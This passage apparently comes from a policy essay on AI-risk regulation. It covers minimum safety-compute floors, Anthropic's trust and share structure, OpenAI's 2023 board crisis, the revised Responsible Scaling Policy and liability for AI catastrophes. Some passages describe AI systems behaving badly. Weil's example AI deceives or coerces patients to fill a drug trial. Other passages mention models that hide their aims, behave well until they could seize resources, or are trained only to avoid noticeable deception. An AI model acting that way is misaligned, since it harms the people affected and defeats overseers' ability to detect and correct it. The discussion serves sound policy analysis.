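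Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict regime could cut the risk to 40 percent, so none of these numbers is evidence that safety research works. In the paper's most pessimistic case, safety research is weak, transfers poorly to stronger models and speeds up capability. A 14.5 percent safety share then lowers the risk from 98.6 to 98.1 percent.

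### Whether developers do too little

A developer ignores most of the harm it might cause, so it has reason to spend too little on safety, but that alone doesn't show that a required minimum would be worth its cost. If three developers each had sales of $11.6 billion a quarter for six quarters, matching Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026, spending 11.5 percent of those sales on safety would cost roughly $24 billion, or $70 per American. At $10 million per life saved, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered each American's risk of death by at least seven in a million.

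The true cost could be higher, because lost services may be worth several times what customers pay for them and revenue is growing fast. But even if it were a hundred times higher, cutting the risk by 0.07 percentage points would justify it. The 14.8 percent share in Gan's scenario cuts the risk by 17 percentage points. So developers are doing too little safety research unless catastrophe is very unlikely or more research would barely reduce the risk. Because the cost is small compared with the possible harm, disagreement about a minimum share should mostly be about whether the research works.

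A low share can also leave out real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited early access so that safety measures could keep up. Both steps cost money, but neither necessarily counts as computing power spent on safety.

### What counts as safety work

Training a model to follow instructions is partly safety work, since a model that ignores its instructions is hard to control. It also made chatbots worth buying. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Every developer would do this training even if no minimum were required, so counting all of it toward the minimum would let every developer pass. But excluding the whole method would be a mistake, because researchers can use the same method to train a model to accept being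 shut down.

Security has a similar problem. Thieves who copied a model could run it without any safeguards, and Lifland and colleagues believe that US companies are far from able to keep out hostile governments. But security also protects a developer's most valuable property, so the company will pay for much of it anyway. It may not pay for the much more expensive protection against a foreign intelligence service. A regulator could count only that extra protection toward the requirement, but would first have to decide how much security a purely commercial company would buy. A floor on computing power would miss most of this work, since security depends mainly on people and equipment.

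Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and the same discovery might help them find a hidden goal and help a product team fix a coding assistant. Lifland and colleagues suggest that auditors could estimate how much a developer would gain from any capability insights and adjust the floor to match. If a quarter of the computing power counted as safety work went to improving products, the floor would have to be 20 units to produce 15 units of safety work. The auditors would have to make that estimate before anyone knew which discoveries would be useful.

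A regulator would also have to decide whether to count monitoring as safety spending, because it may reduce danger today without teaching anyone how to make the next model safer. Anthropic has a system that checks its AI agents' actions before they happen. IT之家 reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Counting only research would give the company a reason to neglect this system, but counting all monitoring would let its safety total rise automatically as it used more agents, even if each agent became no safer.

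The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Removing the material may have cost almost nothing, so a spending floor would give the company almost no credit for it. Yet it was one of the few precautions available, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November and could then no longer rely on blocking dangerous requests on its own servers. The new model was still much better at hacking than the one it replaced, which had scored 33 percent.

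A regulator can recognise safety work in clear cases, such as testing whether a model will deceive its overseers. But much of a developer's research mixes safety with other aims, and the developer knows far more about that research than the regulator does.

### How a company could relabel its spending

Suppose a developer uses 6 percent of its research computing power for safety and another 20 percent for experiments on how models reason. These experiments might help researchers detect deception, and they certainly help build stronger models. If the developer reclassifies all of them as safety, its reported share rises to 26 percent and it meets a 25 percent minimum without changing any experiments.

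A developer could also move work off its books. Lifland and colleagues worry that it might sell computing power to an outside company that uses it to generate training data and then sells the data back. The developer would record the chips as serving a customer, although they helped train its next model. A minimum share of research computing power would then apply to a smaller total. Another company might repeat cheap safety tests thousands of times and accurately label them as safety work, even though they would be nearly worthless.

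Lifland and colleagues' main answer is their publication rule, which lets auditors check whether a company has published its work rather than judge what the work was for. The company could leave out parts approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions, but the auditors would make sure that any capability progress was published.

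Publication works well against the reclassified reasoning experiments but much less well against the repeated tests. An auditor could confirm that the company had published every test, and outside researchers would then have to object that the tests were useless. Starting at 5 percent limits the damage while regulators learn which tricks companies use. Lifland and colleagues chose that level so that little would be lost even if the whole share went to capability.

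### Why a 25 percent floor leaves most of the risk

Even when developers spend the required share honestly, the spending can change how fast they race. Gan's model of three developers racing for a commercial prize shows what might happen if every developer had to raise its safety share. In the first three rows of the table, developers choose their own speed. In the last two, the share that goes to capability research is also fixed. Gan gives the risks and shares for the first three rows. The remaining results, including the finishing times under a floor, follow from the paper's formulas.

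| Safety research | Capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50%, chosen by developers | 18 months | 75% |
| 10% | 59%, chosen by developers | 17 months | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75%, chosen by developers | 16 months | 53.6% |
| 25% | 50%, fixed by law | 18 months | 46% |
| 25% | 5%, fixed by law | 33 months | 12% |

Developers race faster under a 25 percent floor on safety spending, because better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous and so more worthwhile for each of them. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the floor would have lowered the risk by 29 points. Their extra speed cancels almost 8 of those points, about a quarter of the benefit.

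This probably overstates how far developers would go. In the model, they put all the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers, because they earn nothing from sales during the race. A real company would keep selling to pay its bills. The more important limit is that five times as many safety chips produce knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast, which is too slow to make the strongest models safe within 18 months, even if developers didn't speed up at all.

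The last row is close to the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, which combines the 25 percent safety floor with a rule that 70 percent of computing power must serve outside customers, leaving only 5 percent for capability research. Most of the extra reduction in risk comes from the slower pace, which gives safety research almost twice as long. Lifland and colleagues expect the safety work to advance capability as much as another 5 percent in capability research would. In Gan's formulas, that brings the finish forward to about 28 months and raises the risk above 12 percent. With the same 25 percent of computing power spent on safety, the chance of catastrophe can therefore range from small to better than even, depending on what developers are allowed to do with the rest.

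### Work that would have happened anyway

A minimum share for safety does not require more of a developer that already exceeds it. If the minimum were 5 percent of research computing power, Anthropic could cut its share slightly, from 6 percent, but any rival that devoted only 1 percent would have to raise its share. A low minimum therefore mainly affects the least careful developers, and its value depends on how much they already devote to safety, which most of them have not had to publish.

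A higher floor can also add less safety work than the reported increase. Suppose a company uses 6 percent of its chips for safety research and 4 percent for monitoring, which doesn't count towards the floor. If the government required 10 percent for research, the company could comply by moving its monitoring chips to research. Its reported safety research would rise by two-thirds, but its total safety effort would stay the same and it would monitor its AI agents less closely. Similarly, in Tsoy's model of chatbot safety, businesses cut their own safety work as their provider did more.

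Regulators could look for this by recording all of a company's safety investment, including monitoring, security and staff, before the floor takes effect. They would still have to guess how that investment would have changed without the floor. Commercial demand for safety is growing as models become harder to control, and the attack on Hugging Face gave developers more reason to prevent another. A company that reported spending 15 percent on safety in 2027 might have reached 10 percent without the law. Comparing companies that join a pilot with those that don't would help, although the most careful companies would probably volunteer first.

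Required safety work could also reduce future pressure for safety. Companies and governments often act after a visible failure, so preventing small failures might leave them less prepared for a large one. Developers should still fix known faults, since a fault can cause a disaster before it causes a useful warning. But this risk is a reason to prefer research on problems that commercial pressure neglects, such as models that hide their aims, over work that only prevents embarrassing mistakes.

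Using more chips for safety also takes skilled researchers. If Anthropic increased its safety computing power nearly sixfold without adding researchers, each would have nearly six times as much to use. That would allow some experiments now held up by a lack of computing power, but the company would soon have to move people from capability research, hire from outside or let AI systems do more of the work. Hiring might just take researchers from universities and nonprofits that were already working on the same problems. Moving people from capability research would add more safety work and slow the race a little.

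## Companies that bind themselves through charters, trusts and safety policies

Several developers have also adopted safety rules that no government required. But a developer can usually drop a rule it chose to adopt, and will be most tempted to do so when following the rule means giving up the most.

### Promises, policies and commitment devices

Suppose a developer intends to withhold any model that could help someone build a biological weapon until outside testers approve its safeguards. If the chief executive says so in an interview, that is a promise. It becomes a policy once the company writes down which tests count and who decides whether a model has passed. Outsiders can tell more easily when a company breaks a written policy, but the company can still rewrite it. To turn the policy into a commitment device, the company could deposit $1 billion with the testers and forfeit the money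 if it releases the model without their approval.

Four questions help to show how firmly each version would hold:

| | Promise | Policy | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The chief executive | The board | The company and the testers together |
| Who can see a breach? | Mostly staff | Staff, and outsiders if the company publishes its tests | The testers |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody | The board | The testers, who keep the money |
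| Who bears the cost of keeping it? | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |

The last row never changes because delaying a good product costs the company's owners money whatever form the rule takes. The owners therefore have a reason to get the rule changed, and in most companies they elect the board that can change it. Even with the $1 billion deposit, a company would come out ahead by breaking the rule if an early release were worth $5 billion.

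### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance profit, a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but it doesn't set a weight for any of the three.

Anthropic's corporate form allows its directors to delay a model for safety but doesn't require them to. Suppose they are considering a six-week delay. They could approve it for the long-term benefit of humanity, which is part of the company's stated purpose, or reject it for the sake of the shareholders. A Delaware court would normally accept either decision, as long as the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that no person of sound judgment would approve.

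Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests. They must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so about 22,500 shares would be enough. A modest investment fund could meet that requirement, but a person who feared that the next model would kill them could not sue unless they also owned about $2 million in shares.

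Courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so directors of an ordinary company already have a lot of freedom. The public benefit form matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Ordinary directors who have decided to sell control must usually seek the best price, while directors of a public benefit corporation can also consider what the buyer would do with the technology. The form also makes it harder for directors to claim that the law forced them to put profit first. But according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders, which is why Anthropic wanted something more.

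Companies can change their stated purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter aimed at the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that wording, though it is hard to think of a release decision that would satisfy one version and violate another. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only a board proposal and a majority of shareholders' votes to give up public benefit status, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

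Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years. Anthropic plans to publish a report every year. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses its own progress under five headings, beginning with the technical problems of AI safety, and its trust adds a closing commentary. Readers can check the claims, but the company chose the headings, and a poor result would not oblige it to act.

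### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic set out five classes of share in its October prospectus:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
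| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The board has seven seats. General votes fill three, so the co-founders can choose all three directors even if every other shareholder objects. The trust fills the other four, known as Class T directors, although one appointment needs a further approval. The trust's board majority cannot be added to the founders' 50.1 percent because they are shares of different votes.

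The Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent no matter how many new shares the company issues. Four of the seven co-founders have to agree on how to vote it. If they can't, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the number of co-founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could eventually become the only strong counterweight to outside investors.

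Trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. In late October they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth position was vacant. None of the four has had a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may suit its main job of choosing directors. But if the trustees must judge for themselves whether a model is safe, their lack of safety expertise is a weakness, because they would depend on explanations from the executives they are supposed to check.

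The structure does separate the people who decide from the people who pay, because the shareholders who would bear nearly all the cost of a delay have almost no votes to stop one. Lichtenberg's figures imply about 17 billion shares, worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the November closing price. In Gan's model, a six-week delay costs a developer about 4 percent of its value, or $60 billion here. The co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, so they would bear $6 billion of that, or $1.2 billion after giving away the 80 percent of their equity they have pledged. The trustees have no financial stake.

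Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent. Neither stake carries general voting rights, but some suppliers have contracts that let them withhold financing if the company misses agreed conditions. Zinner points out that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

### If the trust wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, the trustees want to hold it back for six months, and the co-founders and other shareholders want to sell it now.

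The trustees can't simply order the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report published just before the filing, described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. But a release date looks like management or strategy, so the trust would probably have to act through the board.

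The trustees need the votes of all four directors they elected to delay the model. If all four agree, the board votes four to three for the delay and can instruct Amodei to hold the model back. If one of them sides with the founders, the delay loses four to three. Directors don't have to obey the trustees who elected them. Each must use their own judgment to balance the three interests, and a conscientious director could decide that medical benefits or the company's finances outweigh the trustees' worries.

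The trust could then remove that director and elect another, but this would take time, and an empty seat is risky in the meantime. The charter in force before the share offering let the chief executive break ties, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If one of the trust's board seats were empty, a four-to-three vote for delay could become a three-to-three tie, which Amodei, as chief executive, would break. This could have happened, because one of those seats had been vacant since May when loops wrote in October.

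The other shareholders can do little at this stage. They can't remove Class T directors, and a lawsuit would probably fail because a delay for safety is well within what a public benefit corporation may do. The founders can't use the Class F share to remove those directors either. A united board majority can therefore hold a model back, at least initially. This is also easier for a board than changing what a company does, because the board only has to refuse permission.

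The trust can therefore shape decisions in advance more easily than it can stop a particular release. If it chooses four cautious directors in January, they can demand tests and set conditions long before a model is ready in June. But if the trust doesn't learn of a problem until June, it may have to replace a director while the rest of the company prepares to launch.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

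Anthropic's trustees have never had final authority over the company. Under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described, sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The forum post *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* examined the voting thresholds and concluded that its earlier concerns about the trust being powerless still applied in some form.

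The charter that loops read in October contained no such override. It let shareholders convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. Keeping those terms private is a serious defect in a commitment device, because investors and employees can't tell how much protection the trust gives if they don't know how many votes would end it.

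The structure in the prospectus gives employees a role, and Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues. On Mowshowitz's reading, neither the founders nor outside investors can overturn the trust's decision alone, and the six-month delay stays in place as long as employees support it.

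Employees are a sensible choice to vote on releases in that some of them have tested the model and know more about it than most trustees or investors. Many at Anthropic were afraid of releasing its strongest models in November 2026. But employees also own shares that could lose value in a delay, and some would hear the case for release from managers who control their careers. People who think a company is too reckless may have already left, which would make the remaining voters less cautious.

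The employees could also decide the dispute without a formal vote. If most of the researchers threatened to leave for a competitor, the board might have to choose between releasing the model and losing the people who knew how to make it safe.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to raise money. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission.

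A cap on returns can make investors more cautious. Suppose a careful plan returns 100 times the investment for certain, and a reckless one has an even chance of returning 1,000 times the investment or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 500 times the investment on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. With a cap of 100 times, it returns only 50 times on average, so the investor prefers the careful plan. But the cap doesn't discourage risks taken to reach it, and an investor who puts in $1 billion can still receive up to $100 billion.

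On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price.

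An independent review attributed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board might have kept more of its staff if it had acted on a specific, well-documented danger, especially if it had explained itself quickly. But the episode showed that a board with full legal authority could still lose within days to a chief executive without a special share, when almost all the staff were able to leave together.

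Anthropic's trust faces the same threat, and the company's co-founders would have more formal power than Altman had. If Class T directors dismissed Amodei as chief executive, the co-founders could still vote to keep him on the board.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the corporation's shares and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The restructuring ended the caps on investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, had investigated the plan and agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it.

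One of those conditions goes beyond the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation by requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. A safety committee of the foundation's board can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a single model. Because attorneys general negotiated the conditions, officials outside the company have a reason to watch for breaches and some authority to respond.

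OpenAI's structure is weaker on independence. At first, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business it was supposed to oversee, though the conditions required at least two directors to be independent of the business within a year. The foundation also has a large financial stake in the business, so it would bear about a quarter of the cost of any delay. Its share of the profits could fund medical research or work on AI safety, so even a public-spirited foundation has a reason to want profits soon.

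### Companies that foundations own

Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that those owned by foundations kept their managers longer, borrowed less and survived longer than others. This fits the idea that an owner who can't easily sell, and has no heirs to enrich, will take a longer view.

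The comparison can't show how much of this the foundations caused. Founders tend to give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so these companies may have been unusually durable from the start. Long survival also doesn't show that a company protects outsiders, since a brewery could last for centuries and still pollute a river. None of these companies faced a race in which a few months' lead might decide the market.

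Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. If the same is true of safety, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a bad sign, and the separation between Anthropic's trustees and its management is an advantage. This is only a suggestion, because the finding is about financial performance.

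Novo Nordisk also shows that a controlling foundation can use its votes to change the board. In October 2025 its foundation demanded more extensive changes to the board than its directors would accept, and the chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's own chair took over as the company's chair. Unlike at OpenAI, employees did not stop the change. However, the foundation acted because it thought the company had been too slow to respond to a changing market for obesity drugs, which shows that a long-term owner can also use its power to speed a company up.

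### The Responsible Scaling Policy before and after February 2026

A charter sets out who makes a decision, while a safety policy is supposed to settle part of the decision in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set security measures and protections against misuse for each level. If a model was about to reach a level before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training until they were.

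In February 2026 Anthropic removed that general obligation. The revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations. Time magazine reported that the company still committed to delaying development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public risk reports, a published list of safety goals, and outside review of its reports in some circumstances.

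| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay? | Protections not ready for a model's safety level | Leaders' judgment that Anthropic is ahead and the risk is significant |
| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Who can see a breach? | Mainly staff and readers of reports on particular models | Also readers of regular risk reports and, sometimes, outside reviewers |
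| Who can enforce it? | The board | The board |
| When do shareholders bear the cost? | Whenever protections are late | Mostly when the company has a lead to spare |

The revision therefore made Anthropic's view of its own risks easier to see, but it became much harder to show that the company had broken a commitment. An outsider could have checked whether a required protection existed, but showing a breach of the new condition would require proving what the company's leaders believed about their rivals.

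Anthropic's main reason was competition. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It argued that if a careful developer stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Anthropic also said that the science of testing had not produced clear answers about when a model crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards.

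The point about testing is strong, because a company that had to pause whenever a test was ambiguous might pause for no good reason. That is a good reason to want a better trigger, such as a decision by outside reviewers, but it doesn't explain why the size of Anthropic's lead should matter.

Competition is harder to accept as a reason for changing a commitment, because Anthropic was already known to have rivals in 2023. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping means losing ground, since a company with a comfortable lead could often stop without falling behind. Mark treats the change as evidence that competition prevents safety and that only an industry-wide rule will work. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

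Like Anthropic, OpenAI has left itself a way to relax its safety requirements. Since April 2025, its safety framework has allowed this if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to some conditions. If each company may lower its standards when the other does, one careless release could weaken both policies.

After the revision, Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 although it had close rivals. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. The delay is evidence about the intentions of Anthropic's current leaders, but it doesn't show that the policy binds them, because they chose both the delay and its length.

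### Amodei's "race to the top"

The decision to keep building when rivals will not stop depends on a broader argument about why a safety-minded company should compete at all. Amodei sets it out in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, roughly as follows:

1. The risk from AI is not fixed. It depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.
2. A careful developer can invent safety methods and show that responsible practices are possible.
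3. Competition for staff, customers and good publicity gives other developers a reason to copy them.
4. This influence is stronger if the careful developer leads the field, although leading also speeds the field up.
5. The improvement in everyone's safety outweighs the extra speed.
6. So the total risk is lower than it would be if the careful developer did not exist.

Amodei's best evidence is for premise 3. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Safety frameworks also spread quickly. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Governments helped by persuading 16 companies to promise such frameworks at a summit in Seoul that year.

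Recruits, however, can reward only what they can see. They can compare published policies, but they can't easily find out whether a safety team gets the chips its company promised. OpenAI's team apparently did not. A rival can therefore win recruits over by copying the visible part of a practice and skipping the expensive part. The February revision is awkward for Amodei's argument for the same reason. Many developers copied the idea of a safety framework, but they made no promise to pause that was firm enough for Anthropic to feel able to keep its own.

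Premise 5 is the hardest to test, since nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. Gan's racing model gives a sense of how much a careful entrant would have to improve safety. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 75 percent with three. To bring the risk back to 53 percent, the third developer's influence would have to cut the hazard from all three by almost half, even if none of them responded by going faster. This is possible, because safety knowledge spreads and one good method could protect every model, but it is much harder than being the most careful company in the race.

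The model assumes that all three developers are equally dangerous and that the third would otherwise not exist. Amodei could reply that Anthropic's researchers and investors would have gone to other developers, so the industry would have moved nearly as fast without Anthropic. This is plausible for the researchers who left OpenAI to found the company, but less so for the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its share offering and the accompanying private sale, because some of that money came from investors who specifically wanted a share in Anthropic.

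Staying in front may also require the most dangerous kind of progress, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that this is Anthropic's core plan and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. If so, premise 4 gives a careful company a reason to be among the first to do something its own chief executive wants the law to limit.

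Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. For now this is a promise rather than a policy, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and only they would know when the condition had been met. Anthropic could make it a policy by naming the test results that would convince them, and could make it harder to abandon by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to halt training when those results appeared.

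## Making developers pay for the risk they create

Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely relies on people who would lose money by stopping. A government could change their incentives by making developers pay for all the harm their models cause. A developer that expects to pay will keep spending on prevention until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage to other people. Spending $10 million on tests would cut the chance to 5 percent, which saves $50 million in expected damage. Another $10 million would cut it to 3 percent and save $20 million. A third $10 million would cut it to 2.5 percent and save only $5 million. A developer that has to pay for the damage will spend $20 million, which is also the best amount for society as a whole. The government doesn't need to know which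 tests to require. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, considers this the main advantage of liability over detailed rules. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he argues that developers know more than Congress about making models safe.

### Paying before or after the harm

| | When the developer pays | Who judges the risk | If no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
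| Liability | After the harm | A court | The developer pays nothing |
| Insurance | Regularly, in advance | The insurer | The insurer keeps the premium |
| Deposit or bond | In advance | The regulator that sets the amount | The developer gets its money back |
| Tax | In advance | The government | The government keeps the tax |

A court can examine an actual accident, so it usually knows more than anyone did beforehand. But it can collect damages only from a developer that still has money. A tax works even if the harm would leave nobody to sue, but the government has to estimate the risk before an accident happens.

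The example above also assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts more often apply negligence, which requires the victim to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. That is hard when nobody knows how to make a model safe. Courts generally don't count "you shouldn't have built it" as a precaution, so negligence gives a developer little reason to delay a model. Weil thinks courts could extend strict liability to advanced AI under an existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, but doesn't expect them to do so by default.

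### A harm larger than the company

A 0.1 percent chance of $10 trillion of harm justifies spending up to $10 billion on prevention. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. If removing the risk cost $3 billion, the company would refuse, even though the public would gain more than three times that amount. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court judgment can't make it pay in full.

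Harm on this scale is possible without extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion in harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The company in the example also has no financial reason to limit the damage once it passes $1 trillion. An emergency plan that would reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save the company nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way.

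No court can collect after extinction, so the expected liability for the worst outcome is zero. The developer's owners and staff would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but far less than having to pay for the whole loss would. Weil imagines a project with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion. At $10 million per life for 8 billion people, the expected loss is $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion. The company still has a strong financial reason to go ahead because it would never have to pay for that loss.

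### Punitive damages for near misses

A court that can't punish a developer for a catastrophe might be able to punish it for a smaller accident that could have become one. Weil proposes using punitive damages for this purpose in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The developer would pay these on top of compensation for the victim's injury, and the amount would reflect the much larger harm that the developer risked.

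Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The system has shown that it will break rules to reach its goal, and its developer couldn't have been certain that it would do so in such a limited way. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's punitive damages:

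S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the harm, as expected when the developer released the system, that no court could ever collect for. C_P is the victim's compensation, and C_T is the total harm that courts could expect to compensate. The last fraction is high if preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and low otherwise.

Suppose the system carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, with an expected harm (N) of $80 billion, and was certain to injure 100 patients, causing each $1 million of harm. Each patient would then receive 1 percent of N, or $800 million, so the developer would pay the full $80 billion for the extinction risk it took.

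That award is 800 times the patient's compensation. The US Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. Weil therefore expects that the change would require legislation, and that even a statute might face a constitutional challenge, although it would at least give developers fair warning.

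### Do small accidents reveal large risks?

The formula has to set higher punitive damages if the smaller accident might never happen. If the drug trial had only a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the expected compensable harm would be $10 million instead of $100 million, and the punitive damages would rise tenfold to $800 billion, because nine times out of ten the developer would pay nothing. At a 5 percent chance they would reach $1.6 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth in November 2026. Rare near misses therefore bring back the original problem of damages that exceed the company's value.

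A larger risk has the same effect. At $10 million per life, even a one-in-80,000 chance of extinction represents $1 trillion of expected harm. If the risk is several percent, as some people fear, no damages award could match the expected harm. The threat of damages could still be a strong deterrent. If a near miss has a 10 percent chance of happening and would bankrupt a $1 trillion company, the company faces an expected loss of $100 billion, compared with $1 billion in the earlier example.

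How common near misses will be depends on how models fail. A model whose only goal is to finish its clinical trial may not try to avoid getting caught. One with larger aims might try to seize resources too early and fail. But a more capable model might behave well until it could succeed, so there would be no small accident to punish first. Weil told AXRP that this is a real concern and that some kinds of catastrophe may need other policies.

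The attack on Hugging Face shows that some serious failures do come before a catastrophe, but not how likely the catastrophe was. If one expert told a jury that the models had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and another said one in a thousand, their figures for N would be $80 billion and $80 trillion. Weil replies that jury errors are acceptable as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. That works for moderate errors, but an $80 trillion award would dominate any average and bankrupt the developer.

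Developers could also prevent the small accidents without removing the danger. For example, they might train a model to avoid deceiving patients only in ways that someone would notice. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and relies on the formula's relevance term to limit it. The term helps only if some accidents still happen, because a developer that eliminated every compensable accident would pay no punitive damages, even if the risk of extinction were unchanged.

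### What insurers covered in 2026

To address a lack of near misses, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance for more capable models. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to accept the risk before training or releasing the model. This would also restrain a developer that sincerely underestimated the danger, since the insurer would make its own estimate.

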